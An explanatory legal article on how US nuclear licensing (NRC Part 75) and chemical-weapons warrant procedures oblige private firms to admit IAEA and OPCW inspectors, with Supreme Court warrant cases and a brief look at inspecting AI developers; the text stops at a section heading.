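# License conditions that oblige private firms to admit international inspectors

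## How a treaty between governments reaches a private company

In an international inspection of a private company, officials of an international organization visit the company's premises to check whether the country where it operates is keeping a treaty promise. Because the government, not the company, signed the treaty, the government must first create in its own law either a duty to admit inspectors or a power of entry. The United States has done both. Civilian nuclear sites must admit inspectors as a condition of their license to operate (the license model). Owners of chemical plants may refuse, and the government must then get a warrant from a judge (the warrant model).

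Two international organizations send the inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, using accounting, monitoring and inspection measures usually called "safeguards". The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans those weapons. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, supplies the inspection teams. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a US agency that licenses civilian reactors, fuel plants and other users of nuclear material. It acts as an intermediary between the IAEA and the companies it licenses.

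### Why the treaty does not bind the company

If a country breaks a treaty, the other members can protest, negotiate, impose sanctions or go to the United Nations Security Council. All of these remedies are directed at the government. A company that turned inspectors away might put its country in breach of the treaty, but the company would have done nothing illegal unless national law made the refusal an offense.

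In the United States, some treaties, called self-executing, become domestic law on ratification. Others have no domestic effect until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. The leading modern case on the difference is the Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), in which a Mexican national on death row in Texas relied on a judgment of the International Court of Justice. That court had found that the United States violated a consular treaty in the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, and that Texas and other states owed them a fresh review of their convictions. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

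Nobody in the case disputed that the United States had an international obligation. The majority held, over three dissents, that Texas courts did not have to carry it out, because the treaties were not self-executing and Congress had passed no statute to implement them. The President could not make the obligation binding on those courts on his own, since it is up to Congress to turn such a treaty into domestic law. Chief Justice Roberts, quoting an 1884 opinion, described a treaty as "primarily a compact between independent nations".

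The dispute concerned a court judgment and state criminal procedure, so it applies to inspections only by analogy, though the analogy is close. Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements* that the Constitution gives the executive branch primary responsibility for entering into international agreements. A President could thus negotiate a right of inspection but lack the power to make a company honor it. The majority still left the President free to seek compliance by other lawful means, and a government can always ask a company to cooperate.

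The drafters of an inspection treaty could in principle try to avoid the problem by making it self-executing, although the treaty would still rank below the Constitution. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires its members to pass national laws to carry it out. The OPCW says these laws are especially important because the inspections are intrusive and cover private chemical enterprises as well as government facilities. According to the OPCW's checklist for legislators, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, national law must contain provisions on inspectors' access to facilities and on the obligations of operators and staff to support the inspection.

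### What an inspector needs before entering

To enter a private plant, an inspector needs a right of access under the treaty, a duty on the company under national law to admit inspectors, and a procedure that the national constitution permits. A weakness in any of these can prevent entry.

The treaty right is usually the easiest to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives OPCW teams the "right to unimpeded access to the inspection site". Inspectors may choose which items to inspect, interview staff, and read records they consider relevant. But most of the matching duties fall on the "inspected State Party", meaning the government, which must let the team into the country, help it reach the site within 12 hours of arrival if necessary, and provide the information it requests.

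For a duty on the company, the nuclear rules offer the clearest example. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1980), which lawyers cite as 10 CFR Part 75, a licensee "shall allow the IAEA opportunity to conduct an NRC-approved inspection". Four links connect that sentence to the treaty level:

1. The United States and the IAEA conclude a safeguards agreement.
2. Congress, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and later statutes, gives a federal agency power over nuclear material and the firms that handle it.
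3. The agency, now the NRC, uses that power to write regulations that match the agreement.
4. The NRC amends the individual company's license where necessary, so that the general rule becomes a set of specific commitments for one plant.

The chemical chain is shorter because the statute Congress passed in 1998 to implement the treaty applies directly to the plant's owner, with no operating license in between. This difference explains much of the contrast between the two models. A regulator that already licenses a company can add a requirement to the license, but without a license, the government has to approach the owner as it would any other private citizen.

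The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and their houses, papers and belongings from "unreasonable searches and seizures". It also provides that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause", and requires a warrant to describe the place and the things in question. The text mentions houses and not factories, but the Supreme Court has long applied it to both. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a business owner had refused to admit inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The Court ruled against the agency, even though a statute authorized it to inspect business premises without a warrant. In the words of the opinion on FindLaw, the Warrant Clause "protects commercial buildings as well as private homes".

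The case involved no treaty and no foreigners. Congress had already required companies to admit inspectors, but for that business the requirement was not enough to allow an inspection without a warrant. An act of Congress that ordered companies to admit an international team without a warrant would face the same test.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of a site in another country. That country's government must then allow the greatest degree of access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights or on searches and seizures. It may not use that clause to hide a violation, and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in some other way. So a national constitution can narrow what inspectors see without putting the country in breach,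 at least in a challenge inspection.

### Licenses, consent and warrants

A license is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as running a nuclear reactor. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under authority from a legislature. A license condition is a requirement that the holder must meet to keep the license. It can be much more specific than a regulation, for example by listing the measuring points in a particular building. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if a nuclear licensee rejects a license amendment that the safeguards agreement calls for, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose it by order.

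If the person in charge of the premises voluntarily consents to let the inspectors in, the government doesn't need a warrant. How much that consent matters depends on what happens after a refusal. Under the chemical weapons provisions in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government then has to persuade a judge to issue a warrant.

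The judge can issue an administrative warrant or a criminal search warrant. For an administrative warrant, the government does not need to suspect a violation, but it must show that it picked the site by neutral criteria, such as random selection from a list of declared plants. This warrant is used for routine inspections, which are scheduled or random checks of sites the country has declared. A criminal search warrant is harder to get because it requires probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring. US law requires one for a challenge inspection when the owner refuses entry, so the government, somewhat oddly, must prove more to get inspectors in when the allegation is more serious.

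License conditions and warrants can coexist in one legal system. The OPCW's *Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), a set of sample clauses for national lawmakers, contains both. The clauses require facilities that make the most tightly controlled chemicals to hold licenses with terms and conditions. Companies must give inspectors access to the site and to relevant records, and a company is presumed to consent unless it objects by a deadline. If it objects, the national authority applies for a warrant, which the court must grant if the treaty's conditions for an inspection are met. An appeal does not hold up the visit, so an objection causes little delay. The OPCW offers these clauses as illustrations, not as model law.

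US courts have only partly settled whether the Constitution allows a license to remove the warrant requirement entirely. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) that officials need a suitable warrant procedure to enter private commercial premises without consent. In a passage reproduced on FindLaw, however, the justices declined to question "licensing programs which require inspections prior to operating a business", and left challenges to such programs for later cases. Courts have also excused officials from the warrant requirement in certain closely regulated industries, such as alcohol and firearms, according to FindLaw.

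### Who stands at the door

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country send officials with the international inspectors, as long as they do not slow the inspectors down. The U.S. Code, however, requires a special agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to accompany each team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not join, presumably so that a treaty visit does not turn into a check on pollution or workplace safety.

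An NRC employee accompanies IAEA inspectors throughout their visits to nuclear sites, and the company may send its own people too. The U.S. Code separately requires US government personnel to be present at all times during inspections under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA access to a wider range of places.

The government also controls what happens before the visit. Notice of an IAEA inspection goes to the State Department, then to the NRC, then to the company. The OPCW sends its notice to the US National Authority, the contact office that every member of the treaty must designate. That office must send the owner written notice of a routine inspection within six hours of receiving the OPCW's notice, or as soon as possible after that. Under the US Code, the notice to the owner must include the inspectors' names and the OPCW's basis for selecting the site. No OPCW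 inspection may take place on US soil without the office's authorization.

If a visitor claims to represent the IAEA, a nuclear licensee must telephone the NRC within an hour about the visitor's credentials and may not admit the visitor until the NRC has confirmed them. In practice, the license therefore obliges the company to admit people whom the US government has already approved.

The inspectors have privileges but almost no power over the company. OPCW inspectors enjoy much of the immunity of diplomats and may bring their own approved equipment, but they may not operate the plant. If an employee will not answer a question, or the government will not permit an interview, the inspectors can record the refusal in their report. Only the host government can apply for a warrant, amend the license, or prosecute a person who willfully obstructs an authorized inspection. Under the OPCW's sample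 clauses, the national escorts make sure that the inspectors keep to the treaty and that the company meets its duties.

The international organizations have no more power over governments than over companies. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA does not punish countries that break the rules. It inspects, weighs the evidence and can make recommendations to the Security Council and member states, which then act according to their own interests. The OPCW can suspend a member's privileges, as it did with Syria in 2021, but it too relies largely on the Security Council and governments for harsher measures.

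### The problem for artificial intelligence

Wasil was writing about a proposal by several scholars and some industry figures, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, for an international artificial intelligence (AI) body modeled on the IAEA. No such body with inspection powers exists. Wasil's cases of resistance, in Iran, Syria and Russia, all concern governments that would not comply. Inspecting a private developer in the United States raises a different difficulty, because even a government that wanted the inspection would need a lawful way to get the inspectors inside.

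The nuclear route starts with a license, and US AI developers have no federal operating license to which a condition could be attached. Congress would have to create one, or find some other federal permission that developers need badly enough to accept inspectors in exchange. The chemical route needs no license, but it does need a statute and criteria that a judge can check. A judge reviewing an application to inspect a chemical plant can check whether the plant had to declare its chemicals and whether the OPCW chose it by the agreed method. For AI, lawmakers would first have to decide which companies must declare what, and what would count as a violation. Courts might also come to treat AI development as a closely regulated industry, and Congress might then be able to authorize inspections without the owner's consent or a warrant.

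## 1967 to 1980: IAEA inspection becomes a duty of US nuclear licensees

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would let the IAEA apply safeguards to nuclear activities in the country, except those with direct national security significance. Governments were then negotiating the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognizes five nuclear weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and requires only the other countries to accept IAEA safeguards. The United States therefore had no duty to accept them, and since it already had the bomb, inspections of its power plants could reveal little about whether it was making more.

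The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1980), the government's daily publication of rules and notices, that Johnson wanted to bring other countries into the treaty. It added that every later president had reaffirmed the policy and that other governments had mentioned it as a factor in their decisions to ratify.

The offer's appeal was partly commercial. The treaty alone would have required a fuel manufacturer in West Germany or Japan to open its plant and accounts to inspectors, but not its American competitors. In *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency Safeguards Requirements for NRC Licensees* (1980), Minogue, Shea and Dircks, who were directors of NRC offices, asked the agency's commissioners to approve the rule that became Part 75. Their paper recorded US companies' views of the arrangement. Exxon Nuclear, a fuel company, told the NRC that an "equal commercial burden"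 rationale lay behind the offer. Allied Chemical, which converted uranium into the gas that enrichment plants use, thought the United States had joined partly to avoid appearing to seek a competitive advantage.

That rationale left American companies little room to negotiate. When General Electric asked for changes to the agreement with the IAEA, the NRC staff replied that President Johnson had offered safeguards of the kind other countries accept under the treaty. The staff considered changing the text neither practical nor desirable, and the NRC had no authority to do so.

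### From the offer to a binding rule

The offer became a formal treaty, the US-IAEA Safeguards Agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/288. It has 90 articles and a protocol, and it follows the IAEA's agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The main difference is that it excludes national security activities. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in June and December 1979, and the Senate gave its consent on July 2, 1980. The NRC published Part 75 on July 31, to take effect when the agreement entered into force, which it did that December.

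The NRC cited existing licensing law as its authority and no statute passed for the purpose. Most of the provisions it listed come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954:

- Sections 53 and 63 cover licenses for special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and source material (natural or depleted uranium, and thorium).
- Sections 103 and 104 cover licenses for reactors and other nuclear facilities. The NRC added them to the list to give itself a more explicit basis for covering companies that hold only a construction permit.
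- Section 122 tells the agency to give effect to the policies in international arrangements.
- Section 161b lets it set standards for possessing and using nuclear material, and section 161o lets it require records, reports and inspections.

Congress had written these broad powers over license holders for a domestic regulator, and the NRC used them to admit IAEA inspectors. The staff also told General Electric that the agreement would be "the law of the land" once in force, so the NRC could grant no exemption that conflicted with it. But the NRC used its new rules to bind companies rather than relying on the agreement alone, and described the rules as the means by which the agreement would apply to licensed activities.

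The rule took more than two years to write. The NRC published a first draft in May 1978 and received comments from 22 organizations. It published a revised draft in July 1979, which drew comments from seven licensees and the Texas Department of Health. NRC's *Modified Small Quantities Protocol* (2018), the notice that later gave Part 75 its present scope, was issued as a final rule without a public comment period, because US law exempts foreign affairs functions from that requirement.

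The companies won some changes. The NRC promised to let them review the safeguards document for their own plant before the United States agreed to it, and it specified the limits on inspectors for each type of inspection. But it rejected most proposals that would have let companies delay a visit. Exxon Nuclear wanted a disputed inspection to wait until a senior NRC official had ruled on the dispute. The NRC in effect wanted its rule to be a model for other governments, and the staff refused because the same procedure in countries without nuclear weapons could stop the IAEA from doing its work.

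For a similar reason, the NRC rejected a proposal to confine inspections to normal working hours and a request from General Electric for 30 days' warning of visits to check plant information. It kept the warning period at three days because the IAEA itself had to give only about a week's notice.

### Which companies and plants the rule covers

Part 75 is broader now than in 1980, when it applied mainly to licensees whose plants were on the list of sites eligible for inspection. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, it applies to anyone licensed by the NRC or by an "Agreement State", a state that has taken over part of the NRC's licensing work. It also applies to holders of construction permits and certificates, and to anyone who possesses nuclear material under NRC regulation. It even covers applicants who want to build a facility or receive nuclear material, so a company can have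 safeguards duties before it has a license.

The rule does not apply to facilities or locations that the US government determines are associated with activities or information of direct national security significance. A company can ask the NRC for an exemption on other grounds, but the exemption must be consistent with the safeguards agreements, compatible with national security and otherwise in the public interest.

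The IAEA does not necessarily inspect every facility covered by Part 75. The United States first draws up the Eligible Facilities List, which names the civilian facilities open to IAEA inspection. The Secretary of State or a designee submits the list to Congress, and it stands unless Congress disapproves. The NRC makes the list available to the public. A "facility" is generally a place licensed to hold more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material, a unit that reflects how useful the material is for weapons. Under the definition the NRC adopted in 1980, one effective kilogram equals 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium or 20,000 kilograms of depleted uranium.

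The IAEA chooses plants from this list, either for full safeguards, including inspections, or under a protocol to the agreement that requires only accounting reports. Some companies wanted the NRC to exclude experimental and research facilities, arguing that they hold little material of concern. The NRC answered that the agreement covered such facilities and that it had no reason to press the IAEA as long as the IAEA's choices followed the agreed criteria.

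The NRC then notifies the company in writing that its facility is subject to IAEA safeguards. The notice remains in effect until the NRC withdraws it in writing. The list still matters after selection because material can move from an inspected plant to a place that inspectors cannot visit. A company planning such a shipment within the United States must tell the NRC at least 20 days before it starts preparing the material, unless the quantity is very small.

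Part 75 may change again. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by November 2026. As of March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed Part 75 among the parts affected by two planned proposals, one on microreactors and the other on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight. In mid-July 2026, eCFR's *IAEA inspections*, a page of the government's online edition of its regulations, still showed the 2018 version of the section on inspections.

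### The plant's description and its license

Inspectors need to know how a plant works before they can verify anything, so the NRC asks the company for "facility information" and sets a deadline. The company describes the plant's purpose and capacity, the layout of its main equipment, the form and flow of nuclear material through it, and the methods for measuring and counting that material. It also supplies a site map and the safety rules that inspectors must follow, but leaves out security rules unless the NRC specifically requests them. Most of this information goes on an IAEA form, the Design Information Questionnaire.

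The United States and the IAEA use the answers to negotiate the facility attachment. This document divides the plant into "material balance areas", for which the company keeps separate accounts, and identifies the "key measurement points" where material enters, leaves or sits in storage in measurable form. It also sets the timing of physical inventories, the reports the company must file, and the points where seals or cameras would be useful.

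Under Part 75 the company gets a reasonable opportunity to take part in developing the document and to comment before the United States agrees to it, but it is not a party to the negotiation. In 1980 the NRC also promised to explain, on request, any conclusion that went against the company's views. Westinghouse had asked for "equal partner" status, which the rule does not give.

Once the attachment exists, the NRC amends the company's license to put it into effect. The amendment specifies the material balance areas, the size of loss the company must report immediately, what it must do when an inspector asks, and which types of plant modification it must report in advance. In 1980 the company had to inform the NRC 70 days before it finished a modification, and now it must do so 180 days before starting one, except in an emergency.

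According to the Federal Register, the 1980 rules gave a company that received the amendment as an order the right to a hearing, unless the NRC found that public health, safety or interest required the order to take effect at once. The NRC cannot amend licenses issued by Agreement States, so in 1980 it arranged to issue equivalent orders to companies holding those licenses under a separate section of the Atomic Energy Act.

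The duty to admit inspectors comes from section 75.8 of the regulation, and the amendment only adds the details for one plant, so a company cannot keep inspectors out by refusing to sign an amendment. It must admit them even while the attachment is still being negotiated, because they may come to check the facility information and the first inventory. Calling the duty a "license condition" is therefore slightly imprecise, though most of these companies come under the rule because they hold a license.

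### What happens during an inspection

Section 75.8 uses the phrase "shall allow" and contains no consent form, refusal procedure or warrant stage. The warrant stage was easier to omit because courts apply constitutional limits more loosely to closely regulated industries.

The limits of this duty depend on the type of inspection. In an ad hoc inspection, the IAEA checks the facility information, the first inventory report and later changes, or verifies material that the company is exporting or importing. A routine inspection follows the facility attachment and covers the agreed strategic points and the company's records. A special inspection can extend to additional places if the IAEA asks and the NRC, in coordination with other federal agencies, finds access necessary. Separate rules govern complementary access under the later Additional Protocol.

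Exxon Nuclear was largely responsible for these distinctions. An early draft treated all inspections alike, and the company objected that a licensee would then have no basis for refusing inspectors unrestricted access to its plant during a supposedly routine visit. The NRC reread the agreement, concluded that access did depend on the type of inspection, and rewrote the section.

The NRC now authorizes each IAEA inspector, in writing or electronically, for specified dates. The 1980 rule was less strict, as was the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, which required companies to recognize anyone with IAEA credentials who had come with an NRC employee in the previous two years. The 2002 edition also allowed inspectors to arrive without an escort if the NRC had confirmed their credentials in writing.

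In 1980, Exxon Nuclear, Westinghouse and Allied Chemical all wanted an NRC employee to escort inspectors on every inspection, and Exxon wanted the right to turn away inspectors who came without one. The NRC agreed to send someone where feasible but insisted that companies admit unaccompanied inspectors, because a staffing problem at the NRC could otherwise put the United States in breach of the agreement. The present rule provides for an escort throughout the inspection but does not specify what the company should do if nobody from the NRC appears.

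At a facility, inspectors on an ad hoc, routine or special inspection may:

- examine the accounting and operating records;
- watch the company measure its material and take samples, and obtain duplicates of the samples;
- check that instruments work and that their calibration is correct;
- arrange to use the IAEA's own equipment for measurement and surveillance;
- take other measures that the IAEA requests and the NRC approves.

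If an inspector asks, the company must also ship samples to the address the inspector gives. It must take other steps in the approach that the United States and the IAEA have approved. These can include letting the IAEA install equipment or put tamper-indicating seals on containers, making extra measurements, or analyzing standard samples that the IAEA supplies to test the plant's laboratory. The company need not do anything that would violate its license or an NRC order.

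If the visit would seriously disrupt work, or if key staff are away, the company should consult the NRC immediately, but the rule does not give it a right to postpone the visit. In 1980 the NRC expected to handle such problems through the agreement's requirement that the IAEA minimize inconvenience.

### Trade secrets and costs

A fuel plant's process can be valuable to competitors, and the inspectors come from many countries. Part 75 gives the company several ways to protect its process. One is to identify a commercially sensitive step when describing the plant and propose a special material balance area around it. Inspectors then verify the material entering and leaving that area without seeing the process inside. The NRC expected to use this method only in exceptional cases.

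The company can also ask the NRC not to send a sensitive document to the IAEA. It must identify the document and give its reasons when it submits the information, and the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate. If the NRC agrees, the IAEA does not receive a copy, but its inspectors can read the document at a place the NRC chooses. Where the agreements permit, the NRC can also withhold facility information from inspectors altogether.

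A company can lose this protection by accident, because a request to withhold a document from the public falls under a different regulation and does not keep the document from the IAEA unless the company specifically says so. General Electric pointed out this danger in 1979 and wanted each facility attachment to list the protected categories of information. The NRC declined because it wanted to make these decisions itself and because the information would probably reach the IAEA before an attachment existed. It promised to put reminders on its forms or in the accompanying letters.

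The IAEA has its own duty to protect commercial secrets. Allied Chemical asked to see the facility attachments of similar plants abroad, hoping to use them as models. Minogue and colleagues replied that the IAEA held those documents in confidence and that the NRC could not get them.

The company pays most of the cost, including the ordinary expense of keeping accounts, filing reports and having staff available during a visit. The IAEA reimburses "extraordinary expenses" that result from its specific requests, but only if it has agreed to them in advance. It also pays for extra measurements or samples that an inspector requests. PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended*, an online summary of an NRC notice, gives an estimate of 3,234 hours of paperwork a year for ten respondents, or about 320 hours each. This figure does not measure the disruption inspections can cause.

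Exxon Nuclear argued that companies were paying for the government's foreign policy with no specific benefit to themselves. It wanted the NRC to guarantee the IAEA's reimbursements and, if necessary, to ask Congress for the power to do so. Allied Chemical wanted the government to pay whenever safeguards cost an American plant more than a similar plant abroad. The NRC staff replied that this was a policy issue they could not resolve in a rulemaking. The staff's proposed rule did exempt companies from NRC fees for work done solely to carry out the agreement.

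### What the NRC can do about a refusal

Part 75 does not authorize anyone to enter a site by force, but refusing inspectors can be very expensive for a company. The NRC can order the company to comply or ask a court for an injunction requiring it to. It can also impose a civil penalty for violating the regulations or the license, and get a court order for payment.

A willful violation of Part 75 can be a crime under section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act if it breaches the duties to admit inspectors, provide facility information, keep accounts or file reports. Criminal penalties do not apply to the section on facility attachments or to any provision that implements the Additional Protocol. Executives who deliberately turned away an authorized team on a routine inspection could therefore face prosecution, while a company that only objected to the terms of its attachment would face an order.

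The NRC can also modify, suspend or revoke the license. This is probably the most serious threat for most companies, since a fuel plant or reactor cannot lawfully operate without a license. The regulation limits this sanction to the NRC's own licensees. A company licensed by an Agreement State faces the other sanctions, but the state controls its license.

### A fuel plant from selection to inspection

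Westinghouse's plant in Columbia, South Carolina, which makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, is a useful example because the company described it to the NRC in some detail in 1979. The following sequence applies the present rules to the plant and does not describe a particular visit.

Full safeguards apply only to a plant that is on the Eligible Facilities List and that the IAEA has selected for them. The agreement then allows 90 days to put the safeguards in place. In 1980 the NRC staff expected the company to have at least half of that time to complete its questionnaire, which would leave up to 45 days to prepare the facility attachment. The United States and the IAEA can extend the 90 days if the plant presents a special problem.

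Westinghouse must also count its uranium and file an initial inventory report. The report must be accurate as of the last day of the month in which the NRC requests it and is due 20 days later. If the request arrives on March 25, the company has six days to prepare for a March 31 count and must file by April 20. General Electric had asked for at least 15 days' notice before the cutoff date, but the NRC could not promise it because the IAEA may choose a plant at any time of the month. After the report is filed, inspectors can make an ad hoc visit to check it against the material in the building.

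In the attachment, the hardest question for Westinghouse was how many material balance areas the plant should have. For each area, the company calculates the "material unaccounted for":

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments and other removals − closing inventory

In an invented example, an area starts with 40,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 100,000 and ships 95,000, so the books show 45,000 kilograms. If the physical count finds 44,990, ten kilograms are unaccounted for. Small differences are normal, because scales and samples are never exact and some uranium sticks to pipes. Inspectors spend much of their time on instruments and samples because they need to know whether a difference is larger than measurement error can explain.

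Westinghouse wanted the whole plant to be one area. It told the NRC that it had never had a significant discrepancy in more than ten years of operation and that the uncertainty in its figures had always been within the NRC's limits. A 1976 IAEA guide suggested dividing this kind of plant into several areas. Dividing the plant makes it easier to locate a loss, but the company has to measure and record material whenever it moves between areas. Westinghouse also objected to treating the natural and depleted uranium that it used to clean production lines in the same way as enriched uranium. The NRC staff settled neither point and replied that the company could comment on the draft attachment. If the United States and the IAEA decided on several areas, the NRC would write them into the license.

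After that, Westinghouse reports each shipment by the end of the next working day and each receipt within ten days. It normally has 30 days from the start of a physical inventory to send the NRC a full list of its material, batch by batch. The NRC passes the reports to the IAEA. The company must telephone the NRC immediately if more uranium disappears than the license allows, or if a seal or barrier unexpectedly fails in a way that would let someone remove material.

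For a routine inspection, the NRC passes on the IAEA's notice and confirms who is coming and when. At the plant, the inspectors compare the records with the reports the IAEA has already received. They go to the key measurement points in the attachment, watch employees weigh containers and draw samples, and take duplicate samples. They may measure some of the uranium with their own instruments and seal containers so that nobody has to measure the contents again on the next visit. To enter a room the attachment does not cover, they must request a special inspection, and the NRC must find the access necessary.

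After the inspectors leave, Westinghouse must still pack the samples under the transport and export rules and send them to the address the inspectors gave. It can then claim the cost of any extra samples from the IAEA, using the documentation procedure in its license.

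## 1967 to 1988: US courts decide when a business can be inspected without a warrant

Part 75 requires nuclear companies to admit IAEA inspectors without a warrant, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows this. The best guidance comes from seven of its decisions between 1967 and 1987, which involved an apartment, a warehouse, a caterer, a pawnshop, a plumbing firm, a quarry and a junkyard. The Court required warrants for regulatory inspections in the first two cases, and in the other five it considered how far to exempt closely regulated industries from that requirement.

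### The warrant requirement of 1967

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that San Francisco could not punish a tenant for refusing to admit housing inspectors without a warrant. In November 1963, an inspector on a routine annual visit to an apartment building had learned that the tenant was living on the ground floor, which the building's permit allegedly did not allow. The tenant turned inspectors away three times in about two weeks, and the city prosecuted him.

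Eight years earlier the Court had upheld a similar conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that health and housing inspections only marginally affected the interests at stake. The *Camara* majority thought this underestimated the problem for the occupant, who cannot tell whether the inspection is necessary, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has proper authority. Under the city's system, the tenant could challenge the inspection only by refusing it and risking a conviction.

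Defenders of warrantless inspections argued that a judge could not usefully review a city's decision to inspect a whole area. The Court responded by changing what the judge has to decide, which was the origin of the administrative warrant. Police looking for stolen goods need probable cause to believe that the goods are in a particular building, but a housing department needs only to show that it has reasonable standards for inspecting an area and that the building meets them. Those standards can be based, for example, on the time since the last inspection or the type of building.

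The Court also asked whether having to get a warrant was "likely to frustrate the governmental purpose behind the search". Nobody had claimed that it would frustrate the enforcement of housing codes. In several later cases, the government won by persuading the justices that a warrant requirement would have that effect.

In the companion case, *See v. Seattle*, the Supreme Court applied the same rule to business premises. The owner of a locked commercial warehouse had been convicted for refusing to admit a fire inspector on a city-wide canvass. The Court reversed the conviction but left licensing programs for later cases.

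### Liquor and guns

The first of those cases was *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). Federal agents asked a liquor dealer to open a locked storeroom, and when the dealer refused, they broke the lock and seized illegal liquor. The Court disapproved of the search on the narrow ground that Congress had set a penalty for refusing entry and had not authorized agents to break in. The penalty was a $500 fine, according to Shipley's *Warrantless Administrative Inspections After Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1979). But the justices also said that Congress had broad power to design inspections for the liquor trade, because the government had long supervised it closely.

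Two years later the Court extended this reasoning to firearms. A pawnshop operator had a federal license to sell sporting weapons, and a Treasury agent asked him to open a locked gun storeroom. The operator asked for a warrant. The agent had none, but showed him the section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that authorized inspections during business hours. The operator read it, said he guessed it was okay, and unlocked the room, where the agent found two sawed-off rifles that the license did not cover.

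The Supreme Court's *United States v. Biswell* (1972) upheld a warrantless search of a gun dealer's premises. Federal firearms control had a shorter history than liquor regulation, but the justices thought inspectors had to be able to arrive unannounced, and perhaps often, to deter illegal sales. A dealer can move a gun in minutes, while most building code violations in a warehouse are hard to hide or correct quickly. The Court allowed inspection without a warrant where a statute specifically authorized it, the federal interest was urgent, and the threat to privacy was modest.

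### A plumbing firm and a quarry

In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the government tried to extend the exception to almost every employer in the country. When an OSHA inspector visited Ferrol Barlow's electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho, in September 1975, Barlow asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let the inspector past the customer area, and refused again after a federal court ordered him to admit the inspector.

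By five votes to three, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Barlow. The statute covered businesses of every kind and gave officials "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. The majority did not believe warrants would cripple OSHA, since most owners would consent and the agency could get a warrant without warning any owner who refused. The Court also declined to decide what the ruling meant for other inspection laws.

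The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) predicted that the ruling would cause trouble for several other federal inspection laws. It was wrong about at least one of them, the mine safety law. It also argued that heavy penalties for refusing entry would be unconstitutional, because they press owners to give up their right to demand a warrant.

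In July 1978 a federal inspector returned to the quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company to see whether it had corrected 25 safety and health violations. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped the inspection and demanded a warrant. The Secretary of Labor proposed a $1,000 penalty for the refusal and sued for a court order barring further refusals.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld warrantless mine inspections, citing three main differences between the mine law and the workplace safety law. The mine law applied to one hazardous industry, required at least four inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines, and specified the standards owners had to meet. It also prohibited forced entry. If an owner refused to admit inspectors, the government had to go to court, where the owner could ask the judge to protect trade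 secrets or other special privacy interests.

Dewey's company objected that federal inspection of quarries went back only to 1966. The Court replied that the length of regulation was relevant but could not be the only test. If only old industries could be inspected without a warrant, it reasoned, inspectors would always need one to enter a nuclear plant, however dangerous, merely because the industry was new. The Court was not ruling on nuclear plants, but this example is the closest the justices came to the subject in these cases.

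### Burger's three conditions

On November 17, 1982, five police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his "police book", the log of vehicles and parts that state law required. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer, and arrested Burger for possessing stolen property. New York's highest court struck down the inspection law because it thought the law only gave the police an easy way to look for evidence of crime.

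The Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) reversed that decision by six votes to three. The majority first decided that junkyards were a closely regulated industry. Owners needed a license and had to keep records and display a registration number, and they faced criminal penalties for violations. Car junkyards were fairly new, but New York had regulated other junk dealers for at least 140 years. Even in such an industry, the majority said, an inspection without a warrant is reasonable only if it meets three conditions:

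1. The government has a "substantial" interest behind the regulatory scheme. New York wanted to reduce car theft, which had cost more than $225 million in the state in 1976.
2. Inspections without warrants are necessary to further the scheme. Stolen cars and parts pass through a junkyard quickly, so the police needed surprise.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must make clear to owners that inspectors will come under the law and for a defined purpose, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion in time, place and scope. New York's law confined inspections to business hours and to records, vehicles and parts that the law covered.

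The majority applied the third condition rather generously. The police had apparently picked Burger's yard from a list that detectives had compiled, but nobody established why they chose it that day. A similar lack of explanation had counted against the government in *Barlow's*. States can give businesses more protection, and five years after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Burger, New York's highest court relied on the state constitution to reject the closely regulated industry exception.

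### Consent or a lower expectation of privacy

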